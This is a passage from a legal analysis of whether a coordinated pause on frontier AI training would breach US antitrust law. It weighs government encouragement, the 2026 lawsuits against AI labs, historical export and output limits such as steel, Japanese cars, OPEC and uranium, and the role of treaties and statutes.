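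Official encouragement could matter more in a criminal case. In *Raley v. Ohio* (1959), the Supreme Court reversed convictions of witnesses who had refused to answer questions after officials told them they had a right to refuse. If the Justice Department had told a lab that its pause was lawful, the lab could argue that prosecution would be similarly unfair. The department's statement would not bar a damages claim by customers, who made no such statement themselves.

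The Supreme Court noted in *Broadcast Music v. CBS* (1979) that a consent judgment, a settlement that a court turns into an order, does not protect a company from claims by people outside the settlement, even if the Justice Department requested the judgment.

### The White House Accord

President Trump gave the industry something more formal than a wink on 29 September 2026, when he hosted the signing of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), the companies agreed to meet regularly, set safety standards and put in place four layers of control:

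1. Internal controls during training and deployment that track whether a model behaves as intended, including whether it hacks into other systems.
2. Internal teams that check those controls and fix problems.
3. Outside auditors who assess the controls independently.
4. A committee of independent directors that reviews the audits and makes sure the company acts on them.

None of these four controls limits how large a model a company may train, how fast it may proceed or when it may release the result. They therefore carry little antitrust risk, and the companies would not need immunity for them.

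The riskier commitments are the regular meetings and the common standards. Suppose the two American labs agreed at one of these meetings that safety required a ceiling of 10^27 floating-point operations. President Trump's signing ceremony would not exempt that agreement from antitrust law, even though he had invited the labs to set standards together. The Accord is voluntary and has no formal enforcement mechanism, and Trump himself described it only as "morally binding".

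*Socony-Vacuum* should still apply even if the labs argue that Trump approved publicly, while the officials in that case approved quietly. Justice Douglas objected that the approval did not come in the form Congress had prescribed. Trump's approval might help the labs show a legitimate purpose if a court applied the rule of reason. It would not help them under the per se rule, and the customers could use the meetings as evidence that the labs had the opportunity to agree.

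### Would the agencies sue?

Federal officials have said more about cooperation on safety than about a pause. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman, gave the first public indication of the administration's view at Georgetown University on 15 September 2026. The Indian Express quoted him as saying that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption. He thought they wanted barriers to entry to protect them from challengers. Ferguson said he was giving his personal opinion, and he did not name Anthropic.

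Stanley Woodward, the associate attorney general who heads the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, was more welcoming. According to the legal publisher Mondaq, he suggested existing law leaves room for coordination on safety and said any frontier lab with a concern "would get a meeting". He mentioned a 2014 statement in which the Justice Department and the FTC told companies that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to violate antitrust law.

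That statement would help labs warn each other about a new form of attack or a dangerous flaw in their models, but it would help little with a pause, because it covered technical information and left out competitively sensitive matters such as output and strategic plans. In the example pause, the labs report their largest planned training runs, which is the kind of information the statement left out.

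The agencies have offered little other guidance since withdrawing their collaboration guidelines in 2024, but by September 2026 the Justice Department was reportedly considering new guidance on AI safety. Courts may find such guidance or a business review letter persuasive, according to Mondaq, even in suits by customers or state attorneys general.

The administration is sympathetic to self-policing, but it is still scrutinizing the companies. The FTC has opened an investigation into several leading AI companies, and Ferguson is a vice chair of the White House task force on how existing liability laws apply to them. Baker Botts says the investigation concerns unfair or deceptive practices and risks to consumers, so it does not appear to target an agreement to slow down. It could still produce testimony and documents about what the companies told each other.

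### The argument over a waiver

In September, Amodei asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that his company did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting work. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, said the company had already been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver for those talks.

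A waiver for conversations might let the labs discuss a ceiling, but it would not let them promise to observe one, as the example pause requires. The industry has also asked for more than Amodei described. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

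Regulators can interpret an exemption Congress has already enacted, as the FTC did for workers' organisations in January 2025, but they cannot create a new one. Even if regulators promised not to sue, customers could still sue the labs for treble damages, so a waiver that protected the labs from those suits would require a statute.

The politics are unfavourable to an antitrust exemption. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, told a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would let the most powerful companies in history collaborate under one. Trump has rejected calls for regulation. The Democrats won back Congress in November and have stressed the need to regulate AI, but a party that wants to regulate these companies may not want to exempt them from antitrust law. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, argued that existing laws cover dangerous and defective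 products and contain no exemption for AI.

Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a small group of commercially aligned companies should not write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request for an exemption a ruse. Jonathan Kanter, who led the Antitrust Division under Biden, said that legitimate collaboration on safety does not need an exemption because antitrust law does not forbid it.

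Many of these critics do not address the question a pause raises. Kanter may well be right that existing law lets labs share information about threats, but that does not mean they can agree to stop training. Mondaq makes this distinction too, warning that a coordinated slowdown may raise greater concerns than one company's decision to pace its own models. If safety work needs no exemption and none is available for a pause, the American labs in version A or B remain subject to ordinary antitrust law.

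Ferguson's point about barriers to entry fits a statutory cap better than a private pause. A statute that capped every developer's training runs could preserve the lead of the companies already at the top. A private pause binds only those who sign it, so a newcomer could use the twelve months to catch up. The customers in the example pause would have a more direct objection, which is that they lost the benefit of competition among the incumbents.

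The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collected the views of unnamed antitrust specialists. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance would be useful. One respondent preferred regulating AI directly, arguing that the developers had shown they could not be relied on to prevent catastrophic harm. Another worried that technology would soon make Congress's rules obsolete, whereas agencies can amend or withdraw guidance. A third thought that any explicit coordination needed an exemption or guidance, to avoid a slippery slope.

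The respondent who worried about obsolete rules also saw a problem with relying on existing law. Officials who approved a slowdown because its safety benefits outweighed the loss of competition would be making the kind of trade-off that the Supreme Court appeared to rule out in *National Society of Professional Engineers*. The respondent still preferred guidance, but this is the most persuasive case for a statute, because guidance cannot let judges count safety as a benefit if existing law forbids it.

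### The lawsuit over "pacing the frontier"

On 18 September 2026, before any formal pause and six days after Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, paying users of AI models brought a private suit against four American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, in the federal district court for the Northern District of California. The four named plaintiffs subscribe to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent a nationwide class of paying subscribers, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. The users are in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*.

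The subscribers say that the companies agreed to slow development and that this would reduce the value of their subscriptions. Much of the alleged coordination took place in public on 12 September, when Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favourably to Amodei's essay. The complaint also cites the July statement in which employees of several labs acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked for government support. The subscribers accept that each company may slow down on its own and that the companies may ask Congress for regulation or even an exemption, but they object to an agreement among the companies in the meantime.

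The subscribers' evidence of an agreement looks thinner than the evidence in the example pause. Welcoming a rival's proposal is not a promise to carry it out, and the statements that Huamani reports set no ceiling, starting date or penalty. The subscribers can present Altman's remark about not waiting for an exemption as a decision to go ahead, while OpenAI can say that he was talking about giving the public confidence in its safety work. Anthropic's later six-week delay would help the subscribers only if they could connect it to a promise from a rival.

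The subscribers would also have to prove a loss. If they paid the same monthly fee for a model that improved more slowly, this would be as hard for them as for the customers in the example pause. The Clayton Act allows an injunction against a threatened loss, so the subscribers could find it easier to stop an agreement than to collect damages for it.

In October, SpaceXAI sought to separate the claims against it from the case and send them to private arbitration, which the subscribers opposed (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). A federal judge refused to separate the claims, according to *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 16 November 2026). That ruling determines who litigates together and does not establish that anyone made an illegal agreement.

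Because liability is joint and several, the other three companies might have to pay for what people lost on Grok subscriptions if SpaceXAI left and the subscribers won, just as the last American lab might have to pay for Chinese sales. They would have a weaker argument against paying than that lab would, because no foreign government ordered SpaceXAI to do anything. Since the defendants and subscribers are American, the case can also proceed without a dispute over comity or the Sherman Act's reach abroad.

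On 12 November, four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXAI. Scripps News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze models, warning of 'catastrophic' risks* reported that the groups had asked the San Francisco Superior Court to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models, under California's unfair competition law. If the judge issued that order after a contested hearing, a lab could obey it without agreeing to anything with its rivals. If the labs instead settled by promising one another a pause, *Broadcast Music* suggests that their customers could still sue, even if the judge had signed the settlement.

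## How have earlier output limits arranged by governments fared?

Governments have arranged limits on what companies produce or export several times since the 1960s, and American buyers and unions have sued over some of them. Most of the limits applied to raw materials or factory goods, and none restricted research. But together they relied on most of the legal devices that might protect the example pause, from an informal request to an act of Congress.

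### The steelmakers' letters

Between 1958 and 1968, American steel imports grew more than tenfold, mostly from Japan and the European Communities, and members of Congress proposed mandatory quotas. The State Department feared that quotas would provoke retaliation and be hard to end. It also advised against agreements with other governments, because official restrictions would cause those governments political trouble at home. So its officials spent the second half of 1968 talking directly to the foreign producers.

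The Japanese and European steel associations then wrote to the Secretary of State that they intended to keep their shipments to the United States below stated tonnages from 1969 to 1971. In May 1972 they sent new letters covering shipments through 1974. They wrote that they assumed the US government would not itself restrict their exports and that their undertakings broke no American law.

Consumers Union challenged the second assumption. It sued State Department officials and steel producers, claiming at first that the arrangement violated Section 1. It later agreed to drop that claim permanently and argued only that the officials had exceeded their powers. The trial judge nevertheless declared that the arrangement was not exempt from antitrust law and that the executive could not exempt it.

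In the D.C. Circuit's *Consumers Union of U.S., Inc. v. Henry A. Kissinger* (1974), Judge McGowan set aside that declaration because the antitrust claim was no longer in the case and nobody in the executive had claimed to grant an exemption. The court held, by two votes to one, that the officials had been free to seek the letters. McGowan reasoned that the letters had no legal force and that the executive had no sanctions to enforce them. He saw this as no different from the warnings presidents often give an industry that they will act if it does not change course. He took no view on whether the steelmakers had violated the Sherman Act.

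McGowan's reasoning protected the State Department but would have hurt the steelmakers in an antitrust case. If nobody could punish them for shipping more steel, they had no compulsion defence. Washington had encouraged them, but *Socony-Vacuum* had already established that encouragement from American officials confers no immunity. The letters would have been good evidence of an agreement, since the producers had written through their associations.

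In Section 607 of the Trade Act of 1974, which became law on 3 January 1975, Congress protected everyone who negotiated or carried out the steel limits from damages and penalties under federal antitrust law and similar state laws. The text, in the U.S. Code's *Voluntary limitations on exports of steel to United States* (1975), requires that the companies made the arrangement before 3 January 1975 at the request of the Secretary of State or his delegate, and that it ended by 1 January 1975. Because the arrangement had to end before the Act became law, the section gave the producers no protection for a new one.

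The steel letters fall between versions A and B of the example pause, because a government had asked for the limits but no government had ordered them. The two American labs would be in much the same position if the White House encouraged them to join. Congress could later protect them retroactively from antitrust liability, as it did the steelmakers, but the steelmakers had limited their exports for six years before they got that protection. A lab's general counsel would be unlikely to advise signing a pause in reliance on a law that Congress might never pass.

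### Tokyo's limit on car exports

By 1980 General Motors, Ford and Chrysler were losing billions of dollars, while Japanese manufacturers had taken about 22 per cent of the American car market. The carworkers' union and Ford asked for protection under American trade law, which required imports to be a substantial cause of the damage. The International Trade Commission ruled by three votes to two that they were not. It put more blame on the recession and on the American carmakers' shortage of small cars.

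This left President Reagan without the usual legal basis for restricting imports, although he had told Chrysler workers during his campaign that the government should persuade Japan to slow its exports. Cohen, in *The Route to Japan's Voluntary Export Restraints on Automobiles*, describes a cabinet divided between free traders and members who favoured temporary limits. They compromised on inducing Japan to limit its own exports. After the commission's ruling, it was uncertain whether Reagan's trade representative had the authority to negotiate even this. According to Matsushita (1987), in *A Japanese View of United States Trade Laws*, the representative was therefore "explaining" the American industry's plight to Tokyo and expecting Japan to act.

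The first plan raised a problem under US antitrust law. In March 1981 Japan's trade minister hoped that the carmakers would agree on limits voluntarily, and his government said it had no plans to use legal powers. US Attorney General William French Smith responded with an opinion that any such limit needed legal force behind it, as The Christian Science Monitor reported in *US says any auto curb by Japan needs legal grit* (1981). Time's *How Japan Does It* reported that Smith treated a "voluntary" deal as an antitrust violation in his memo.

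Tokyo changed the plan. On 1 May it announced a ceiling of 1.68 million cars for the first year, and on 7 May its ambassador, Yoshio Okawara, explained the scheme to Smith in a letter and asked for his support. Smith replied the same day. Matsushita and Repeta (1982), in *Restricting the Supply of Japanese Automobiles*, reproduce both letters. Smith based his answer on the following features of the scheme:

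1. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) would decide, at its own discretion, how many cars each company could export to the United States.
2. MITI would send each company a written directive stating its maximum for a specified period.
3. Each company would send MITI accurate monthly reports of its exports.
4. The directive would warn that if any company threatened to exceed its limit, the government would promptly require export licences for cars, and MITI would refuse licences above the limit.
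5. Exporting without a licence would then be illegal in Japan, and the government would punish it with fines or other sanctions.

Smith concluded that the carmakers' compliance "would properly be viewed as having been compelled by the Japanese government". His department thought the scheme, including MITI's division of the total among the companies, would not violate US antitrust law, and he believed American courts would probably agree.

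The directives were weaker in Japanese law than Smith's letter suggests. Matsushita and Repeta found no statute that expressly authorised MITI to issue them. They were administrative guidance, the informal requests Japanese ministries usually used to steer companies, and scholars agreed that companies could legally refuse them. The car scheme differed because the government had publicly committed to imposing a licensing system if any company disobeyed, and it claimed clear statutory authority to do so. A Chinese regulator that prefers to steer its labs informally could likewise announce in advance which formal power it would use against a lab that ignored its requests.

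The Japanese government had also learned to explain its orders sooner. In 1975, after American companies had sued Japanese television makers, MITI told the court that it had directed the manufacturers to agree on minimum prices and that they had "no alternative". In 1981, it described its orders before anyone had sued. Explaining the orders before a lawsuit is clearly better for the companies, because the Supreme Court's 2018 ruling gives judges reason to be cautious about an account of foreign law written for a pending case.

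Matsushita and Repeta thought the carmakers' losses showed that they had not acted willingly. By one estimate, each car sold in America earned its manufacturer between $1,300 and $1,800. The presidents of Toyota and Nissan objected publicly, although Matsushita and Repeta assumed that this reaction had been arranged beforehand. Cohen later concluded that the limits had given the larger Japanese manufacturers windfall profits, presumably because scarce cars sold for more. Matsushita and Repeta had seen this possibility, and noted that a ministry that assigns each company its share is an ideal enforcer for a cartel. If Cohen is right, the carmakers' reluctance was poor evidence that they were compelled, and a defence would have had to rest on the directives and the threat of licensing.

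Smith's letter could not stop private lawsuits. Matsushita and Repeta thought dealers in Japanese cars were best placed to sue, because the limit cut their supplies. But they found it "unimaginable" that an American court would refuse to protect a scheme that the US government had urged Japan to adopt. No reported judgment seems to have tested their prediction. The Congressional Research Service (1980, later updated) recorded that Japan kept the same ceiling for a second year.

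The car scheme is the best model for the foreign labs in version B, but it differs from the example pause in important ways. MITI gave each company its own number, and the companies reported only to the ministry. Smith's letter did not cover promises among competitors or reports to a joint inspector. For its two labs to come within the letter, Beijing would have to give each a written ceiling and collect the reports itself.

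The scheme is of very little use to the American labs as a precedent. No American carmaker had to limit its production in 1981, so Smith did not have to consider a company that limited its own output at home while foreign competitors obeyed their government. His letter also approved limits that his own administration had asked for. An administration that opposed a training pause would have no reason to write a similar letter.

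### Production limits set by oil states

In December 1978 an American trade union, the International Association of Machinists, sued the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) and its thirteen member states for fixing the price of oil. The states unanimously adopted production limits and royalties, and the union alleged that crude oil had become at least ten times as expensive since they began doing so. The trial judge ruled out damages early on because the union's members had not bought directly from the alleged cartel, which left only the union's request for an injunction against the thirteen governments.

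In *International Association of Machinists and Aerospace Workers v. OPEC*, the trial judge held that OPEC's member states were immune because setting the terms on which oil leaves a state's territory is a governmental activity rather than a commercial one. The Ninth Circuit reached the same result in 1981 under the act of state doctrine. Judge Choy, who had also written the *Timberlane* opinion, reasoned that an injunction would tell foreign states how to use their own natural resources, while a ruling that OPEC's conduct was lawful might strengthen its position if Congress or the president later condemned that conduct. He also saw no international consensus against cartels of this kind.

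Antonin Scalia, then a law professor in Chicago, represented the OPEC states on appeal. As a Supreme Court justice, he later wrote both *Kirkpatrick*, which narrowed the act of state doctrine, and *Weltover*, which broadened the commercial exception to immunity. The Transnational Litigation Blog uses the OPEC case to show how much the interpretation of both doctrines has changed. Judge Choy relied partly on the risk of insulting foreign governments, but since *Kirkpatrick* that risk is no longer enough to apply the act of state doctrine.

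American petrol retailers later sued oil companies instead of states. Some defendants, such as Saudi Aramco and Venezuela's Citgo, belonged to OPEC governments. Others did not, including Lukoil, a privately owned Russian company, and Motiva, which Shell and a Saudi state company owned in equal shares. In *Spectrum Stores Inc v. Citgo Petroleum Corporation* (2011), the Fifth Circuit upheld the dismissal of the claims against all of them.

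Judge Jolly found that the complaints described an agreement among states about how much oil to extract, in which the companies only assisted. He therefore applied the political question doctrine, under which federal courts cannot decide matters that the Constitution leaves to the president and Congress. He held in the alternative that the act of state doctrine barred the claims. The opinion does not discuss *Kirkpatrick*, which makes this second ground less persuasive.

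Jolly's court had asked for the executive's opinion and gave it great weight. The Departments of State, Treasury, Energy and Justice warned that the suits could disrupt oil imports and harm cooperation on terrorism and nuclear proliferation. They also pointed to more than 35 years of dealing with oil-producing states through diplomacy instead of antitrust litigation. Eleven foreign governments also filed briefs.

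Jolly also relied on the NOPEC bills, which would have made OPEC's production limits illegal. Versions had passed the House of Representatives in 2007 and 2008, and the most recent one left enforcement to the Justice Department. He inferred that both political branches wanted to avoid private lawsuits, but that is a lot to infer from a bill that had not become law. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in October 2011, according to SCOTUSblog's *Spectrum Stores, Inc. v. Citgo Petroleum Corp* (2011).

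The oil cases are closer to version C of the example pause than to version B. If governments agreed on the ceiling for training runs and the labs only applied it, the labs could argue, as Lukoil did successfully, that the customers were really attacking an agreement among states. In version B the labs made the agreement themselves. The petrol retailers made a similar allegation, that the companies also agreed to restrict refining, partly in the United States, but they gave no details of such an agreement and the claim failed. The customers in the example pause would have those details, because they could quote the labs' promise word for word.

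Even in version C, the comparison is imperfect. Jolly treated control of natural resources as inherently a matter for the state, whereas a training run is a private company's project on chips it owns or rents. He also stressed that each state decides how much oil to extract within its own territory. That reasoning would fit a Chinese lab that stops training in Hangzhou, but not an American lab that stops in Texas.

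### Uranium and the blocking statutes

The uranium cartel of the 1970s resembles version B most closely. The United States had largely closed its market to foreign uranium in the 1960s by refusing to enrich it for American reactors. In 1972 producers from Canada, Australia, South Africa and France, together with the British company Rio Tinto-Zinc, agreed on minimum prices and divided up customers in other countries. Several governments supported them. Canada encouraged the arrangement, took part through state-owned companies and used its control over exports to enforce minimum prices.

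Westinghouse, the American reactor manufacturer, had promised utilities large amounts of uranium at fixed prices without first buying enough of it. The market price rose from about $6 a pound in 1972 to around $40 in 1976. Westinghouse announced in 1975 that it would not deliver on the agreed terms, and the utilities sued. In 1976 Westinghouse filed suit in Chicago against 29 uranium producers, claiming that they had raised prices and refused to sell to it.

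Nine foreign producers refused to appear in court, and the trial judge entered default judgments against them on liability. The governments of Australia, Britain, Canada and South Africa argued in briefs that the American court should not exercise jurisdiction. The Seventh Circuit rejected their argument in *In re Uranium Antitrust Litigation* (1980) and said the governments had "subserviently" presented the absent companies' case. It upheld the trial judge's decision to go ahead, citing the seriousness of the charges, the complexity of the case and the companies' attitude.

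Because the nine producers did not appear in court, no court decided whether their governments had compelled them. They might have had trouble arguing compulsion even if they had appeared, since they had agreed on prices with each other as well as obeying officials. In 1981 Canada charged six uranium companies under its own competition law, which suggests that the government did not regard everything they had done as its own policy. Canada's Supreme Court later held that the two state-owned companies were immune. Westinghouse eventually settled with the producers.

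The Canadian government's involvement did not protect an American participant, Gulf Oil, from prosecution in the US. Gulf's Canadian subsidiary had joined the cartel, and Gulf maintained that the Canadian government had insisted on it, but the US Justice Department still brought a criminal charge. In 1978 Gulf pleaded no contest to a misdemeanour and paid a fine of $40,000, which was trivial for a company of its size.

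Other governments responded with blocking statutes, which obstruct foreign litigation. In 1976 Canada banned the disclosure of documents about the uranium arrangement, and Australia gave its attorney general power to keep evidence from foreign courts. Australia added restrictions on enforcing foreign antitrust judgments in 1979. Britain's Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980 went furthest:

- A minister can forbid companies to hand documents to foreign courts or to obey certain foreign trade measures.
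- British courts may not enforce a foreign judgment for multiple damages, such as treble damages.
- A British company that has paid such a judgment can generally sue in Britain to recover the part that exceeds the plaintiff's actual loss.

If the European lab in the example pause were British and paid customers $600 million for a proven loss of $200 million, it could try to recover the other $400 million from them in a British court. This would be worth doing if the customers had property in Britain. But a blocking statute cannot stop an American court from seizing the lab's assets in the United States.

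A ban on disclosure may also hurt the company it is meant to protect. The trial judge in Chicago ordered uranium producers to hand over documents despite foreign laws against releasing them. In a related case, however, the Tenth Circuit held in 1977 that a trial court should not have punished the producer Rio Algom for withholding documents that Canadian law forbade it to release. A Chinese lab could face the same conflict between a US court order and China's Data Security Law.

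Matsushita and Repeta contrasted blocking statutes with Japan's handling of car exports, which they called "submissive" towards American antitrust law. Japan's approach looks more useful to a lab with American customers because it offers a defence that an American judge can accept, while a blocking statute mainly limits the damage after the lab has lost the case.

### Sharing oil in an emergency

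After the oil embargo of 1973–74, industrial countries signed the Agreement on an International Energy Program, which became the basis of the International Energy Agency (IEA). They agreed to share oil if supplies fell by 7 per cent or more. Private companies handled most of that oil, so in an emergency they would have to exchange information about supplies and agree on where to send cargoes. Competitors who did this on their own would risk an antitrust case.

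Congress dealt with the risk in the Energy Policy and Conservation Act of 1975. The relevant provision, 42 U.S.C. 6272, gives oil companies a defence in civil and criminal antitrust cases, including cases under similar state laws, for developing and carrying out approved plans under the IEA's programme. Participation remains voluntary. Companies must meet detailed conditions:

- **Approval.** The Attorney General must approve an agreement or plan, after consulting the FTC, before companies carry it out. Both agencies take part in developing it and monitor how it works.
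- **Meetings.** The companies' meetings must generally be open to interested people and to congressional committees, after advance notice with an agenda. A full-time federal employee must ordinarily call and chair them. Meetings of the IEA's own bodies need not be open or have an American official in the chair, but a federal employee must still be present.
- **Records.** Companies must keep a full record of each meeting, with a verbatim transcript where practicable, and of their other communications about the plan. The records go to the Department of Energy, and the Justice Department and the FTC can inspect them.
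- **Scope.** What a company did to carry out a plan must appear in the approved plan or fall within its reasonable contemplation. The company has to prove that it qualifies, but a plaintiff can defeat the defence by proving that it acted for the purpose of injuring competition.

The same section gives companies a defence to breach-of-contract claims if the breach resulted mainly from carrying out the plan in an emergency. A lab that had promised business customers its next model by a certain date would want a similar defence.

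This is the most useful precedent for the American labs because it protects American companies that coordinate with foreign competitors, and it does so against customers and state attorneys general as well as federal prosecutors. No court seems to have ruled on the defence, so it is unclear how strictly a judge would read the conditions. But the labs would have written conditions to follow, which the steelmakers did not have while their limits were in force.

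The oil provision still differs from version C in two ways. Oil companies under the IEA programme move a scarce product to where governments think it is needed, while a training pause prevents a product from being made, and Congress might be more reluctant to grant a defence for that. Version C's statute also orders the American labs to stop, whereas the oil companies only have permission to cooperate.

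The oil provision makes keeping detailed records a condition of the defence. Congress could set the same condition for a pause, so that the joint inspector's files would help the labs in court rather than the plaintiffs.

### What separated the protected companies from the exposed ones

| Arrangement | Who set the limits | Main protection | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel, 1969–74 | Foreign producers, after talks with the State Department | None until Section 607 | The plaintiff dropped its antitrust claim; Congress granted immunity afterwards |
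| Japanese cars, from 1981 | MITI, for each company | Written directives, a threat of licensing and the Attorney General's letter | No known antitrust judgment against the carmakers |
| OPEC oil | The member states | Act of state and political question doctrines | Courts dismissed both suits |
| Uranium, 1970s | The producers, with several governments' support | Blocking statutes in their own countries | Default judgments, then settlements; an American company paid a fine |
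| IEA oil sharing | Plans that the Attorney General approves | A statutory defence | No known ruling on the defence |

Washington's attitude explains much of the difference. The US government had asked for the car limits, supported dismissal of the petrol retailers' suits and helped create the IEA, but it prosecuted Gulf over uranium. But its support was not enough by itself. The steelmakers had acted at the State Department's request from the beginning and still needed Congress to protect them.

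Where there was no American statute, the protected companies could also show that a foreign government had made the decision. MITI chose each carmaker's quota, and the OPEC states chose their own production limits. The uranium producers also had government support, but they had negotiated prices and customers among themselves. In version B, the foreign labs' position could become less like the uranium producers' and more like the carmakers' if their governments set each lab's ceiling and the labs made no promises to one another.

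That change would not help the two American labs. Motiva, an American company, escaped the petrol retailers' suit because the court saw it as assisting foreign states' decisions about foreign oil, whereas the labs would be limiting their own work in the United States. Of these precedents, only the IEA provision protected American companies in advance for coordinating with competitors at home, and that protection required an act of Congress.

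## Can a treaty take the pause out of antitrust law?

In version C of the example pause, the United States, China and the European Union sign a treaty that caps training runs at 10^27 floating-point operations for twelve months, and each passes a law to enforce the cap. The American statute would give American labs a legal duty to stop, which they lack in versions A and B. The treaty alone might not create that duty, because a treaty may have no effect in an American court until Congress legislates, even if the president has signed it and the Senate has approved it.

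### When a court will apply a treaty

A president may ratify a treaty only if two-thirds of the senators present consent. Ratification binds the United States to the other parties, but it does not always make the treaty enforceable in American courts. Courts apply self-executing treaties directly, as if they were statutes. Other treaties only promise that the government will act later, and courts cannot enforce them without an implementing statute.

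The Supreme Court explained the difference in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). The Texas police had never told José Medellín, a Mexican on death row for murder, that he could contact his consulate, although a treaty gave him that right. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had to review his case and those of about fifty other Mexicans, and President George W. Bush told state courts to comply. The Supreme Court held, six to three, that Texas did not have to. Under the United Nations Charter, each member "undertakes to comply" with the international court's decisions, and Chief Justice John Roberts read those words as a promise that the political branches would act in the future. The United States still owed Mexico the review, but neither the treaties nor the president's order required a Texas court to provide it.

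Justice Stephen Breyer objected in dissent that a treaty's wording reveals little about whether courts can apply it without a statute, because countries have different rules on this and negotiators rarely write with American courts in mind. He would have considered whether the treaty's subject was one that judges are suited to decide. Even on his approach, a cap on training runs would probably need a statute, because someone would have to define a run, inspect data centres and set penalties.

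If a court applied a pause treaty directly, the treaty could override the Sherman Act where the two conflicted. The Supreme Court held in 1888 that when a statute and a self-executing treaty conflict, the later one prevails. But when the Senate consents to a treaty, it often declares that the treaty is not self-executing, and the usual view is that a treaty cannot create a federal crime by itself. Governments that wanted to prosecute secret training would therefore need Congress to pass a law anyway.

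### Agreements that never go to the Senate

Presidents make most international agreements without the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty requires. Statutes authorise some of these agreements in advance, and both houses of Congress approve others by simple majority, as they usually do for trade deals. Congress could use the second method to approve the pause and enact the cap in the same bill. A sole executive agreement, which the president makes on his own authority, is much weaker.

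*United States v. Guy W. Capps* (1953) shows why. In 1948 the State Department agreed with Canada that Canadian potatoes would enter the United States only for planting, to protect American farmers who grew potatoes for eating. Guy W. Capps, an importer in Virginia, promised a Canadian exporter that a shipment was for planting, then sold it to a grocery chain. The US government sued for damages. The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and neighbouring states, held that the agreement with Canada was void because the president had not followed the procedure Congress had set for restricting farm imports. The Supreme Court upheld the result in 1955 on another ground, without endorsing this reasoning. But the principle fits the Constitution, which gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce.

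Congress has already made a rule for agreements among competitors. The president likewise cannot suspend it by making a deal with another government, such as an agreement with Beijing that American labs will stop training.

Executive agreements have some legal force. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Supreme Court let the president move American companies' claims against Iran out of US courts as part of the deal that freed the hostages in Tehran. It did so largely because Congress had long accepted such settlements. In 2003 the Court held that agreements with Germany and other countries overrode a California law on Holocaust-era insurance. A pause agreement might therefore displace some claims under state antitrust law. But in *Medellín* the Court treated these precedents as a narrow line of cases about settling claims, and the customers in the example pause could still sue under Section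 1.

### Why obeying a law is not a conspiracy

A lab that obeys a cap passed by Congress has not made an agreement with anyone by doing so. The leading case is *Fisher v. City of Berkeley* (1986), the rent-control case that Judge Wesley compared with the vitamin C exporters' position. Justice Thurgood Marshall accepted that the landlords would probably have broken the law if they had agreed among themselves to charge the same rents. But the city alone had imposed the rent ceilings, and the Court upheld its ordinance with one dissent.

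A federal cap on training would be safer from antitrust challenge than Berkeley's ordinance, because Congress wrote the Sherman Act and can limit it. Berkeley had to show that its local rule was compatible with the federal statute. Felstead writes, slightly more cautiously, that the antitrust problem would "largely fall away" under a statutory duty to stop.

The qualification matters because governments sometimes enforce limits that companies have chosen, which Marshall called hybrid restraints. In a 1951 case, Louisiana required retailers to charge the minimum price that a liquor distributor had fixed with other retailers. In a 1980 case, California required wine producers and wholesalers to file price schedules and then held wholesalers to them. The Supreme Court found that both schemes violated the Sherman Act because the state had chosen none of the prices. Marshall also warned that a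 private cartel might hide behind a "gauzy cloak of state involvement", though he saw no sign of this in Berkeley.

Congress should therefore set the training ceiling itself or have an agency set it. If a state legislature ordered developers to follow whatever ceiling the leading labs had adopted in an industry forum, it would be giving legal force to a private decision. If Congress did the same, it could still expressly exempt the labs from antitrust law, but a judge might hesitate to infer an exemption if the statute did not mention antitrust.

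### A draft treaty

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, offer a full text that shows what a pause treaty might ask of governments. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to stop the development of AI far more capable than people until somebody knows how to make it safe. Their draft has fifteen articles and puts a coalition under the leadership of the United States and China. It divides training runs by size:

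| Size of run, in floating-point operations | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Above 10^24 | Banned |
| From 10^22 to 10^24 | The developer reports the run beforehand, and American and Chinese inspectors must approve it in writing |
| Below 10^22 | No approval or oversight |
| Above 10^23, as further training of a model that predates the treaty | Banned |

The draft treaty's main ceiling is a thousand times lower than the one in the example pause. Scher and colleagues estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took 3 × 10^24 operations, so the draft would have banned it. The treaty would also have no end date, and its restrictions might last for decades.

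The draft places its obligations on governments. Each party "agrees to ban and prohibit" the largest training runs and not to permit them within its jurisdiction. After *Medellín*, a US court would almost certainly read this as a promise to legislate. The draft also requires each party to pass whatever statutes it needs to punish banned research. Scher and colleagues cite two American precedents for restricting private industry under a treaty: the 1998 act implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention and the amendments to the Clean Air Act that followed the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer.

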